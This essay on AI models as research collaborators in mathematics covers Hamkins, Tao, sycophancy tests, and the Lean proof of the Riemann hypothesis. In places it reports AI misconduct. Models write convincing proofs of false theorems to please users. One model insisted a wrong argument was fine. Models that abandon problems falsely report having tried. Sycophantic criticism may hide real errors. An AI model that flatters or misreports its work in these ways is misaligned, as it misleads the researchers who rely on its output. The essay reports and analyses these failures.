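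According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, so someone else had already decided that the task was worth doing. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

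### Whether better prompts get better answers

Usage records, such as the data behind Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude usage, can be used to compare how sophisticated people's prompts are with how sophisticated the answers are. Even a very strong correlation between the two wouldn't prove that writing a better prompt improves the answer.

Suppose half of all prompts come from pupils asking about fractions, half come from researchers asking about group theory, and Claude answers each question at the level it requires, regardless of wording. The researchers would write more sophisticated prompts and get more sophisticated answers, so the two would be strongly correlated. But a pupil who rewrote a question in academic language would learn nothing more about fractions.

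Claude may also imitate the user's style, in which case an expertly worded prompt makes the answer sound more expert but may not make it more correct. In long conversations, the answers can also influence the prompts, because users can learn the right terms from a good first answer and use them in the next prompt.

Outside researchers have had little chance to test these explanations. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI developers' published analyses often answer the developers' own questions rather than those of independent researchers. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data. Independent studies can also be unreliable. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now carries a note about a 2024 study it cited by Aidan Toner-Rodgers. The Massachusetts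 Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers did the work, has said that it has no confidence in the data.

In a proper test, researchers would write each question in several ways, assign the versions at random and have someone grade the answers without seeing the prompts. They would also have to separate the effect of a prompt's style from the effect of the information in it. The Merlin-Bench results suggest that the information matters more, because the model did much better with details about the task than with only a general description of the method.

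## How a model compares with a human collaborator

Many researchers judge a language model by comparing it with people they have worked with. Joel David Hamkins, a logician and philosopher at Notre Dame, has nearly a hundred coauthors, and one of his partnerships is a good example of what a human collaborator can contribute.

### Infinite chess with a chess master

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, Hamkins describes his work on infinite chess, which uses the ordinary pieces on a board without edges. The game has no standard starting position, so Hamkins set out to design positions that White is certain to win but where Black decides how long the win takes. In the simplest kind, Black can in effect name any number, say a million, and White then needs at least that many moves. Logicians give such a position the value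 ω, the first infinite number. In a position of value ω², Black first chooses how many times to name a number, then names a new one each time the last runs out.

Hamkins knew from the theory what each position had to do, but he wasn't a strong enough chess player to be sure that it worked. He drew up almost all the positions, and his coauthor Corey Evans, a US national master, kept finding mistakes in them, such as an undefended pawn that broke the argument or a supposedly trapped bishop that could escape. After many rounds they had correct positions of value ω, ω² and ω³. Hamkins's doctoral student Norman Perlmutter joined them for a second paper, which reached ω⁴, a record at the time.

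Evans supplied a skill that Hamkins lacked and criticism he couldn't have produced himself. They already knew each other, since Evans had been a graduate student at Hamkins's university and had coached his son. Both remembered why earlier positions had failed, and both signed the result, so a mistake would have embarrassed them both. Perlmutter got a record-setting paper while he was still in training. This account is one partner's fond recollection, and many human collaborations go worse.

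### Students, colleagues and a partner to avoid

The best-known comparison between a model and a human partner came in September 2024 from Terence Tao, who had been testing OpenAI's o1. He said it was like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, as Nicholson (2026) recalls in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*. But according to The Decoder's *Renowned mathematician Terence Tao envisions AI-powered "industrial-scale mathematics"*, Tao was more patient with a student who failed completely, because the student could learn from the failure. A model might change its approach when he corrected it, but it often slipped back, and every new session started from scratch.

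By March 2026 Tao was calling models "ready for primetime", but he was more reserved about them as conversation partners. In OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), he said he used models to search the literature, write code and prove lemmas he could prove himself but couldn't be bothered to. He still preferred pen and paper or a colleague for the hardest part of a problem. These views are compatible because most of the hours in a research project don't go into its hardest part.

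In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a group of machine learning theorists compares working with an AI agent to working with a "smart, broadly educated but occasionally error-prone colleague". In three weeks they produced a 50-page paper that would normally have taken months. They sketched each argument in a few sentences, as they would for a coauthor, and the agent turned the sketch into a formal theorem and proof. Without being asked, it also proved a lemma they didn't know, which simplified one of their main arguments.

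About a quarter of the agent's proofs were wrong. If a result depends on five such proofs and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is only about 24%. The theorists could cope with this because they already knew roughly how the proofs should go, and once they found a mistake, an agent could often repair it.

Hamkins had a much worse experience. At the end of 2025 he said that models had been of "basically zero" help to him in mathematics. The answers were wrong, and when he pointed out the exact error, the model would respond that the argument was fine. He said he would refuse to talk again to a person who did that. He thought models were geared to produce something that looks like a proof, and compared this with his undergraduate homework, which he had typeset so beautifully that it looked like a textbook and he stopped noticing the mistakes.

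Only Tao named a model, in his 2024 comparison. Hamkins mentioned "paid models", and the theorists named none for their project, which seems to date from summer 2025. All of these comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra and its results in First Proof, so the error rates are out of date. In a declaration that Tao published in September (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, acknowledge that models can now solve major open problems in many fields.

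Hamkins also wondered whether the ideas in other people's success stories came from the mathematicians rather than the models. That suspicion was reasonable at the time, but it can't apply to the result on the zeta function's zeros, because Sumner had no mathematical ideas to give Claude.

Some mathematicians reject the comparison with a human collaborator. *Thinking Hard Above AI* (Bumpus, 2026) follows a group of social scientists and psychologists who argue that language models are a cultural and social technology, not intelligent agents. On this view, a model is more like a library than a colleague, because it gives its user access to what other people have written. Hamkins said something similar when he guessed that the training data included his own answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer each other's questions. His host replied that Hamkins was then essentially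 talking to himself. The comparison with a library accounts well for the information a model can provide, but it is less helpful for deciding how to work with one, because a model, unlike a library, can produce new arguments in defence of a wrong proof.

### Building on earlier attempts

Tao's main objection to models as partners concerns how an idea develops. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, he described to Patel how he works with another person on a problem neither knows how to solve. One of them has a promising idea, they test it, it fails, and they modify it. Over time they learn what works and what doesn't, until they see a way forward.

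He compared models to machines that can jump two metres high in a dark mountain range. They clear every wall below that height, including some that no person had climbed. But they either reach the top or fall back. They can't hold on partway up, pull someone else up and jump again from there. When the session ends, the model keeps no memory of what it did and has no new skill to use on a related problem. Patel's examples were Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, which were current at the time.

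Agents can now build on partial progress, which Tao thought models couldn't do. They keep notes that they reread in each new session, and in Sumner's project, the subagent that reached two thirds started from another subagent's proof for a half. Alpöge and Claude's six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis also look more like Tao's description of two colleagues than like a series of jumps. Tao had expected such a problem to be solved by people working with very powerful AI, not by a model alone.

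His second claim, that a model doesn't become a better mathematician by working on a problem, has held up better. Conversations don't change the model, although the developer may later use them to train a successor. Tao guessed that one session might make up 0.001% of the successor's training data. Written notes can partly make up for this, as Terra's study guides did on Merlin-Bench. But people also learn things they never write down. Hamkins, for example, presumably got better at caging bishops after Evans had freed enough of them.

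Notes can also be incomplete. The theorists' agent finished a small part of their project perfectly in a few minutes, and they told it that this part was done. For days afterwards, it kept suggesting that they return to that part, even though they repeatedly told it not to. A human colleague who did this would seem either very forgetful or very rude, but the theorists concluded that the agent had only an incomplete summary of their earlier work.

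People forget a lot too. Tao started writing up on his blog what he learned, partly because he would understand an argument and be unable to reconstruct it six months later. The probabilist Hugo Duminil-Copin admits he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, more or less accepted Tao's criticism when they appeared together in March 2026. The transcript mixes up the speakers, but evidently Chen said that OpenAI had started a team for interactive agents. He wanted a model that comes back with partial work, lets the user change its direction and feels like a "thought partner", and he hoped to have one within a year. When another speaker asked how anyone could score how well colleagues work together, Chen said he thought it was possible. Scoring collaboration will probably be harder than scoring proofs, because a proof is either right or wrong,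 while a colleague's good question may only help weeks later.

### Knowing when to object

Evans was useful because he told Hamkins when a position didn't work. Models often fail to do this, and researchers call their tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Suppose a user asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, but it looks plausible because the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. A sycophantic model would write an invalid proof instead of pointing out the error as a good colleague would.

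INSAIT's *BrokenMath* tests models this way with 504 false theorems, which the researchers derived from competition problems and had experts check. Even GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, wrote convincing proofs of some of them. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, who tried the free version of ChatGPT 5.2, thinks the need to appease the user is one of the main reasons such systems are so bad. These models are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how often a current one would give in.

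Hamkins had the opposite problem, since his models refused to admit their mistakes. But standing firm is a fault only when the model is wrong. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to explain its apparent mistakes on Raju's physics problems, it attributed them to errors in the human solutions, and it was mostly right. A sycophantic model would have found mistakes in its own work.

A researcher needs a partner who objects much more often to false claims than to true ones. Suppose 70% of the claims a mathematician brings are true. The table shows how informative the reactions of three hypothetical partners would be.

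| Partner | Objects to false claims | Objects to true claims | Chance the claim is true after approval | Chance the claim is false after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good critic | 80% | 10% | 91% | 77% |
| Flatterer | 10% | 2% | 72% | 68% |
| Fault-finder | 95% | 80% | 90% | 34% |

A mathematician who is 70% sure of an argument should remain about 70% sure after hearing approval from a model that approves almost everything, or objections from one that objects to almost everything. Telling a model to be sceptical may only replace indiscriminate approval with indiscriminate objections, leaving the user to check a long list of imaginary errors.

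In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) of Université Paris Cité explains that he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

The most useful objection is one that the user can check. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes having Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an introduction to a technical subject that he needed for a proof in Lean. He read it and noticed nothing wrong. He then passed it to a team whose AI tool translates mathematics into Lean, and they told him that one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample. Buzzard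 found this much more powerful than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow. Anyone can check a counterexample, so it doesn't matter whether the critic tends to flatter or find fault. However, models had written the false claim, so this wasn't quite a test of whether a tool will contradict its user.

Sycophancy may also be getting harder to notice. The software engineer Sean Goedecke warns that a newer model can quickly judge how much its user knows and then offer criticism that is interesting but never threatening. A mathematician might get sensible remarks about notation and conclude that the model is being frank, even though it hasn't mentioned a false lemma.

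### Breadth, speed and patience

A current model has more knowledge than any human colleague. Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, writes that frontier models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field and the neighbouring ones. This is valuable because an argument can be standard in one field and unknown in the next. Tao has traditionally dealt with this by making friends with mathematicians in other areas, who teach him their basic tricks. Someone at a small university who has no such friends probably gains more from a model than Tao does.

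Tao also sees a disadvantage in knowing every technique. He has sometimes solved a problem with a heavy method he knew would work, then learned from someone else that a much simpler one would have been enough. A colleague who has never heard of the heavy method can't use it and may find the simple one. He also values chance conversations in corridors, because they bring up things he wouldn't have thought to ask about. A model mostly answers the question it is given, although the theorists' unexpected lemma suggests that it sometimes goes further.

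Models are very fast and don't tire of a user's questions, but they don't always persist with a problem. Chen, again apparently, described models that test a few cases, give up on the problem as too hard and falsely report having tried. The theorists' agent had the opposite weakness. It could write complicated working code very quickly, and then spend hours failing to make a program print which round of a loop it was on. A human programmer would have asked for help within minutes. Tao found that following up a model's suggestions for the hard part of a proof often took more time than it saved, so a fast partner helps only if someone can tell early which suggestions to ignore.

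### When the model takes the technical lead

The theorists first gave the agent outlines of proofs and had it fill in the details. They write that the AI has contributed key ideas to more recent papers. A few days after the tool corrected his introduction, Buzzard took part in a project where the model did nearly all the mathematics.

If a group has four elements, combining any element with itself four times gets back to the start, as four quarter turns do. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck asked whether something similar holds for group schemes, a generalization of groups from algebraic geometry. Buzzard had once spent a week on the question. On 11 July 2026 a correspondent told him that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample of order four, and sent him a 12-page argument. Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal mathematics by AI and asked for a proof in Lean. Four hours later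 he had one written by Claude Fable. He needed less than five minutes to check that the theorem used only standard definitions and matched his correspondent's claim, and that Lean accepted the proof.

Buzzard's contribution was to insist on a standard of proof, check that the formal statement was the right one, and recognize that the result mattered. He found the result far more interesting than the famous counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. Alpöge did much more for the Riemann hypothesis, but he too was following Claude by the end.

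In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck describes a similar division of roles. He says models can manage more elaborate constructions than people because they can keep track of more parts at once. But he said in June that they don't understand why anyone is working on the problem. He solves a problem as part of a broader programme, while models "don't have broader agendas". In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to take advantage of this division. He thinks they should spend less time asking what will happen to mathematics, which makes them spectators, and more time deciding what they want to happen.

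People may not be the only ones choosing what to research for much longer. Many scientists already ask ChatGPT what they should investigate, and a developer can write a long-term agenda into a prompt. But a mathematician who accepts a model's suggestion still decides that it is worth years of work and has to defend that decision to colleagues and funders.

The person also remains responsible for errors, which can be uncomfortable when the model understands the argument better. Hamkins could rely on Evans's chess because Evans was answerable for it, but a person working with a model has to answer for the whole argument. Idrissi is happy for a model to supply the key idea of a proof, but he won't put his name to an argument just because it sounds convincing. He trusts a model's argument less than one from a colleague whose work he knows. Because a company can update a model overnight, he wants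 people to keep checking even a model with an excellent record.

Lean reduces the need for this kind of trust, so in a project that uses it, it matters much less whether a contributor is a student, a stranger or a model. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Lean lets people divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, knowing that every piece is correct. Tao hopes this will allow a proper division of labour in mathematics, where one person chooses problems, another proposes strategies and a third explains the results, with AI filling any gaps.

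Credit is less of a problem with a model than with a human collaborator. At the March event, an OpenAI speaker said that AI doesn't want credit. A mathematician can therefore show a model a half-finished idea without worrying about having to share authorship with it. The company that runs the model may want credit, however, since OpenAI and Anthropic are now solving open problems themselves.

The largest difference between a model and a junior colleague may be that the junior colleague learns from the work. Schwartz estimates that his physics paper would have taken far longer with a student than with Claude, but that the student would have become a better physicist. The theorists worry that doctoral students who ask AI for proofs won't develop the judgement they need to use AI well, and recommend that junior researchers write some papers without it. Buzzard, quoted in Silicon Reckoner, thinks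 that any doctoral student who isn't paying $200 a month for the best models is crazy. Students could follow both pieces of advice by using models on only some projects, but they would be competing for jobs with people who use them on everything.

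## Whether a finished proof gives understanding

Advising students to do some of their mathematics without a model makes sense only if finding a proof teaches them something that being given one doesn't. Mathematicians who believe it does often cite the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* by Thurston, a leading geometer of his time.

### Truth and understanding

Thurston measures mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. One of his examples is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted one they could understand, not because many of them doubted the result.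 He compares this with people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't really want the list.

His view leads to an argument about AI. A proof establishes that a theorem is true, but understanding why it is true is something more, and people often gain this understanding while they search for the proof. Someone who asks a model for the finished proof would therefore be certain that the theorem is true but miss much of the understanding.

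Even a proof in school algebra can give certainty without understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, discusses the old observation that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the result into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Every step is correct, but the proof doesn't seem to explain how anyone would find the formula. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. So the product of two sums of two squares is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

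Lean would accept both proofs, but the one with norms is much easier to adapt. If √−2 replaces i, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

Thurston gives less support to the premise that understanding comes from the search. He says the joys of mathematics include learning a way of thinking from another person or a text, as well as discovering something new. He does describe how finished proofs can fail to help other people. Early in his career he proved some dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. He blames his papers, which assumed background that few readers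 had. He also blames his mistaken belief that people only wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for theorems. With his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on teaching. He sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish some theorems he could already prove, and the field thrived.

These are one man's memories of two fields that differed in other ways. Still, OpenAI's 372 results from October could plausibly affect some small subfields the way the foliation papers affected theirs.

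Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, a Fields medallist like Thurston, told Quanta Magazine that AI models could cause mathematicians to lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. For instance, someone who has tried a dozen approaches that failed knows what went wrong with each, but a finished proof rarely mentions them.

Thurston wrote his essay to defend himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had argued that mathematicians should clearly separate speculation from proof, and they had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he was describing the understanding a teacher might want for students, which is usually not enough for developing a subject further. They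 called traditional papers the whetstones that give mastery its final edge, and they valued written proofs as a source of techniques for other problems. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who describe their work very differently. His essay therefore strongly expresses what many mathematicians want, but it can't settle what mathematics is for.

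### A proof longer than anyone can read

In August 2026 Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. In ordinary mathematical writing the argument ran to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, but Landymore reports that this was a joke. Thurston thought specialists could read and understand a paper of 15 or 20 pages in a few hours or perhaps days. The proof is as long as 3,000 papers of 20 pages, so a specialist who read the equivalent of one paper every day would need more than eight years. In its original form,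 it came close to what *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had warned of in September, proofs too complicated for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

The proof also draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than those of any of the other four proofs, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting is rough, since it relies on the names of files and results, and Zador says he isn't a mathematician. But if the measure is even roughly right, it helps to explain why the proof is so hard to present. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of his own proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts.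 Hardly anyone will be familiar with all the fields that the Riemann proof uses.

Alpöge guided the work closely, but his understanding is still weaker in the parts that Claude worked out. He plans to do his best to understand the whole argument, speak about it and write it up properly. Claude took over in the area that Alpöge knew least about to begin with, so he would probably have understood those parts less well in any case. His gaps are therefore only weak evidence that people understand results they find themselves better than results a model finds for them.

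### Two weeks of explanation

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas on the web, breaks the proof into 14 components and links each to the Lean code. It also summarizes the argument in three sentences that a non-specialist can roughly follow with some help. The proof controls the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to x and the count's expected value. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.7 would make this difference swing up and down by about x to the power 0.7, ignoring constant factors. At x = 10¹⁰, that is about 10 million. The hard part of the proof is an estimate that keeps the difference below a limit only slightly larger than √x, which is 100,000 in this example, over long ranges of x that start as far out as one likes. The estimate limits only the upward swings, but this is enough because the difference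 can't keep swinging down that far without also swinging up.

So no zero lies to the right of the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, there are none on the left either.

A reader who follows this can explain how the estimate leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the estimate is true. According to the atlas, the estimate depends on the chains of theta lifts that Claude suggested and several other advanced tools. The atlas also shows specialists that the difficulty lies in the estimate, so they can concentrate on it and take the step from there to the hypothesis as well understood.

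The number theorist Michael Rubinstein published a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page second version a day later. He wrote the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and describes it as an aid to studying the proof. It puts the argument in the classical language of his field and works out the simplest case in full. It derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from a main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two other estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Those 13 precise statements are still much easier to work on than 175,187 files of code, because a mathematician can pick one and try to understand why it holds.

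On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so Alpöge was right to bet that most of his argument was unnecessary. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines, presumably because code that people can follow needs more room. If it turned into prose at the same rate as the original, it would fill roughly 1,000 pages, which a determined specialist could read in a few months.

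Olga Holtz drew on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average taken only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She states that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound this requires. By 2 December, Rubinstein and Holtz had both found better ways to get from an estimate about primes to the Riemann hypothesis, but neither had given a human-readable proof of the estimate.

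The day before, Jack Thorne had given a talk on the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre. Thorne is an expert on automorphic forms and their links with Galois theory, which the estimate depends on, so he is better placed than most to explain it. Lean's community had certified the proof ten days earlier, so the audience presumably didn't come to find out whether it was correct. This fits Thurston's view of the four-colour theorem very well.

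Models have also produced explanations for the public. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction to the zeta function. Readers can switch on primes one at a time and see which whole numbers they produce when multiplied together. It teaches well, but it mostly explains what the hypothesis means, which people have been doing for over a century. Explaining why the new estimate holds is much harder because there are no earlier explanations to learn from.

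Two weeks is very short compared with the years Thurston spent teaching his ideas about three-dimensional spaces before other mathematicians could work with them comfortably. He already understood the ideas when he started teaching them.

### Learning from an answer

Critics of asking a model only for the answer may be claiming that people who do this understand less, that they necessarily understand less, or that this loss of understanding matters.

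There is fairly good evidence that people understand less on average when a model gives them the answer, at least when they first receive it. The pupils in Turkey and the programmers who learned Trio both did worse afterwards if they had used a model that would do the work for them. Neither group was doing research, and how much understanding mathematicians lose is unknown. In an extreme case, Sumner supplied no mathematics for the result on the zeta function's zeros, and nothing suggests that he could explain why it holds.

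The claim that people are bound to understand less is much harder to defend. Mathematicians learn most of the theorems they know by reading or hearing about them. Avigad, citing Poincaré, writes that a reader has to check each step of a proof and also see why the steps come in this order and how someone could have found them. Hamami and Morris (2023) argue in *Understanding in Mathematics* that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. A reader can do this without having taken part in the discovery. In the sums of two squares example, the plan is to look for a number system in which a² + b² is a norm, and a student who is told this can rebuild the proof without help.

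People can even learn things they hadn't asked about from a model's answer. In October 2025 five mathematicians were looking for pairs of orderings of a deck of cards that maximise a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and wrote about 50 lines of Python. As they worked through the code, Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. They studied this version and found that the orderings lying between such a pair form an enormous hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that this structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". Nobody had guided AlphaEvolve towards hypercubes. The mathematicians found the structure afterwards, by studying a program short enough to analyse by hand.

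The result on the zeros of the zeta function is similar, since Lamzouri soon simplified Claude's unguided proof and went beyond it. The Riemann proof had an expert guide throughout, yet no one has written a readable explanation of its central estimate. So at least in these two cases, specialists' understanding of a result soon after its release depended more on the length and difficulty of the proof than on how much someone had guided the model.

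This doesn't resolve Venkatesh's concern, because reconstructing the plan of a finished proof exercises a different skill from finding a plan without one. If people stopped searching for proofs themselves, they might still understand individual theorems but gradually lose the intuition needed to give guidance like Alpöge's. These cases can't test that claim because it concerns the effects of years of habit.

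### Whether models explain well

If models explained their proofs well, reading a proof might become as instructive as talking with its discoverer. Tao thinks their record so far is mixed. Their texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give an overview that lets a reader decide whether the argument is worth the time. He expects considerable improvement, although good exposition is a less well-defined training target than a correct proof. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that training a model only for formal correctness could lead to "odorless" proofs, which would look well written and pass every check but give much less insight into the wider field than a reader would expect.

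Mathematicians shorten their proofs with lemmas, which they prove once and then cite. If a lemma takes 50 lines to prove and the main proof needs it 20 times, proving it once and citing it takes about 70 lines, while repeating the argument each time would take 1,000. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared formal proofs with versions that use no such shortcuts. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, while proofs in Mathlib, which people wrote, achieved 73%. Among proofs that use no automated proof tools, the figures were 55% for AI-written proofs and 86% for Mathlib.

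Good lemmas matter for understanding because they are often the parts of a proof that people remember and reuse. Mathlib's community has edited the library for years with reuse in mind, while many AI-written proofs are closer to first drafts, so part of the gap between them may reflect a lack of editing. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof, which Claude helped with, shows how much editing can improve a proof.

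Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that standard, the Riemann proof is still far from understood. Understanding also depends on what a person already knows. The norm proof is short only for someone comfortable with complex numbers, and a chain of theta lifts may one day seem just as natural to number theorists.

In *Mathematicians* (2026), the topologist Michael Freedman, who also works with an AI company, advises colleagues to let AIs teach them everything they can about a problem before trying to solve it, and to "push them until they are stuck". The mathematician then knows all the relevant background and only has to find a new perspective. Freedman writes that the models have already made mathematicians study harder than they have since school. Mathematicians who follow his advice don't have to choose between asking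 for the answer and finding everything alone. Their approach resembles that of the chat users in the Trio experiment who asked only about concepts.

Freedman's advice assumes that the model gets stuck before the person does. He named the Riemann hypothesis as one of the hard problems people should think about, and Alpöge announced his proof six days later. Near the end of that project, Alpöge struggled to keep up with Claude. Freedman thinks a problem that a model can solve by itself wasn't hard enough, but that standard leaves people with fewer and fewer problems. His advice may stay useful longer as a way to learn than as a way to find something the models can't.

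### Proofs that people take on trust

Mathematicians also rely on many human proofs that they have never read. They quickly accepted and cited Thurston's main theorem about three-dimensional spaces, partly because they trusted him and partly because he had convinced experts in person. When he published papers with the substance of the proof, he got almost no feedback. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof takes up roughly 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles, and far more people use the result than have read the proof.

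De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own expertise and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. But they think a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that its special value is that anyone can in principle check it without trusting somebody else. A Lean proof gives people some of this independence, since Rubinstein and others reran the checks on their own computers. But they had to trust the checking programs, and the checks didn't show them why the theorem is true.

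Trust in a human proof usually also rests on someone who can answer questions about it. A topologist who doubted a step in Thurston's theorem could ask him. Alpöge can answer such questions about the toy version and his choice of automorphic forms, but on other points he has to rely on Claude's summaries. But Lean's check is more reliable than an expert's judgment. Thurston praised how experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year. The experts' understanding had led them to the right conclusion, but it hadn't shown them that the written proof was incomplete.

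*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further than De Toffoli and Duede and calls a verified proof a dead end if people can't read it, because it transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". That describes Lean's verdict, but the code contains more information. Sernau's team found a proof in the original code that was more than 200 times shorter, Rubinstein extracted 13 precise statements from it, and it also yielded a 265-page guide. Readers still need a great deal of help to get more than the verdict, and this help currently comes mostly from other models.

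### What the loss would cost

Whether it matters that nobody understands a proof depends partly on what someone wants from mathematics. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) name four functions of mathematics, which are to discover fundamental truths, form part of human culture, provide tools for applications, and develop people's ability to think. An engineer who needs a formula can use a verified one without knowing the proof, as most engineers already do. But a proof that nobody understands adds little to human culture and doesn't develop anyone's ability to think. Its value for discovering truths is less clear. Etingof and Gerovitch think this function includes expanding human understanding, but someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true needs only a verified proof.

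*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to knowledge. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was valuable despite a fatal error, which Percy Heawood found 11 years later. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on the same ideas. A model that produces only correct proofs could still contribute less than Kempe did if nobody can learn anything from them. However, a model may be able to build on its own proofs, so research could continue without people understanding it. The practical argument for human understanding would then be weaker, and the case for it would depend more on culture and education.

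*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) raises the concern that funding bodies will stop seeing a need to pay for human comprehension once machines can produce and check theorems. This concern is realistic because universities have long used published theorems as evidence that a mathematician understands something, and models have made theorems unreliable as evidence of that.

Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to change what they reward. They criticize an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication lists, much as Thurston criticized credit for theorems. They want mathematicians to aim instead for intellectual agency, by which they mean deep understanding, judgement, vision, communication and care for a shared culture. They propose that hiring and graduate education rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work. Such tests are slower and more subjective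 than counting papers, and they may favour confident speakers, but an expert's follow-up questions are hard to answer about a proof one doesn't understand.

Insisting on understanding every result before building on it would also limit the pace of research. Models can already produce results much faster than people can absorb them, so a mathematician who insists on this will gain little from having more results. Pixton finds that his own understanding is the main limit on his research. Mathematicians who build on results they don't understand can go faster, but they will find it harder to notice when the model has answered the wrong question.
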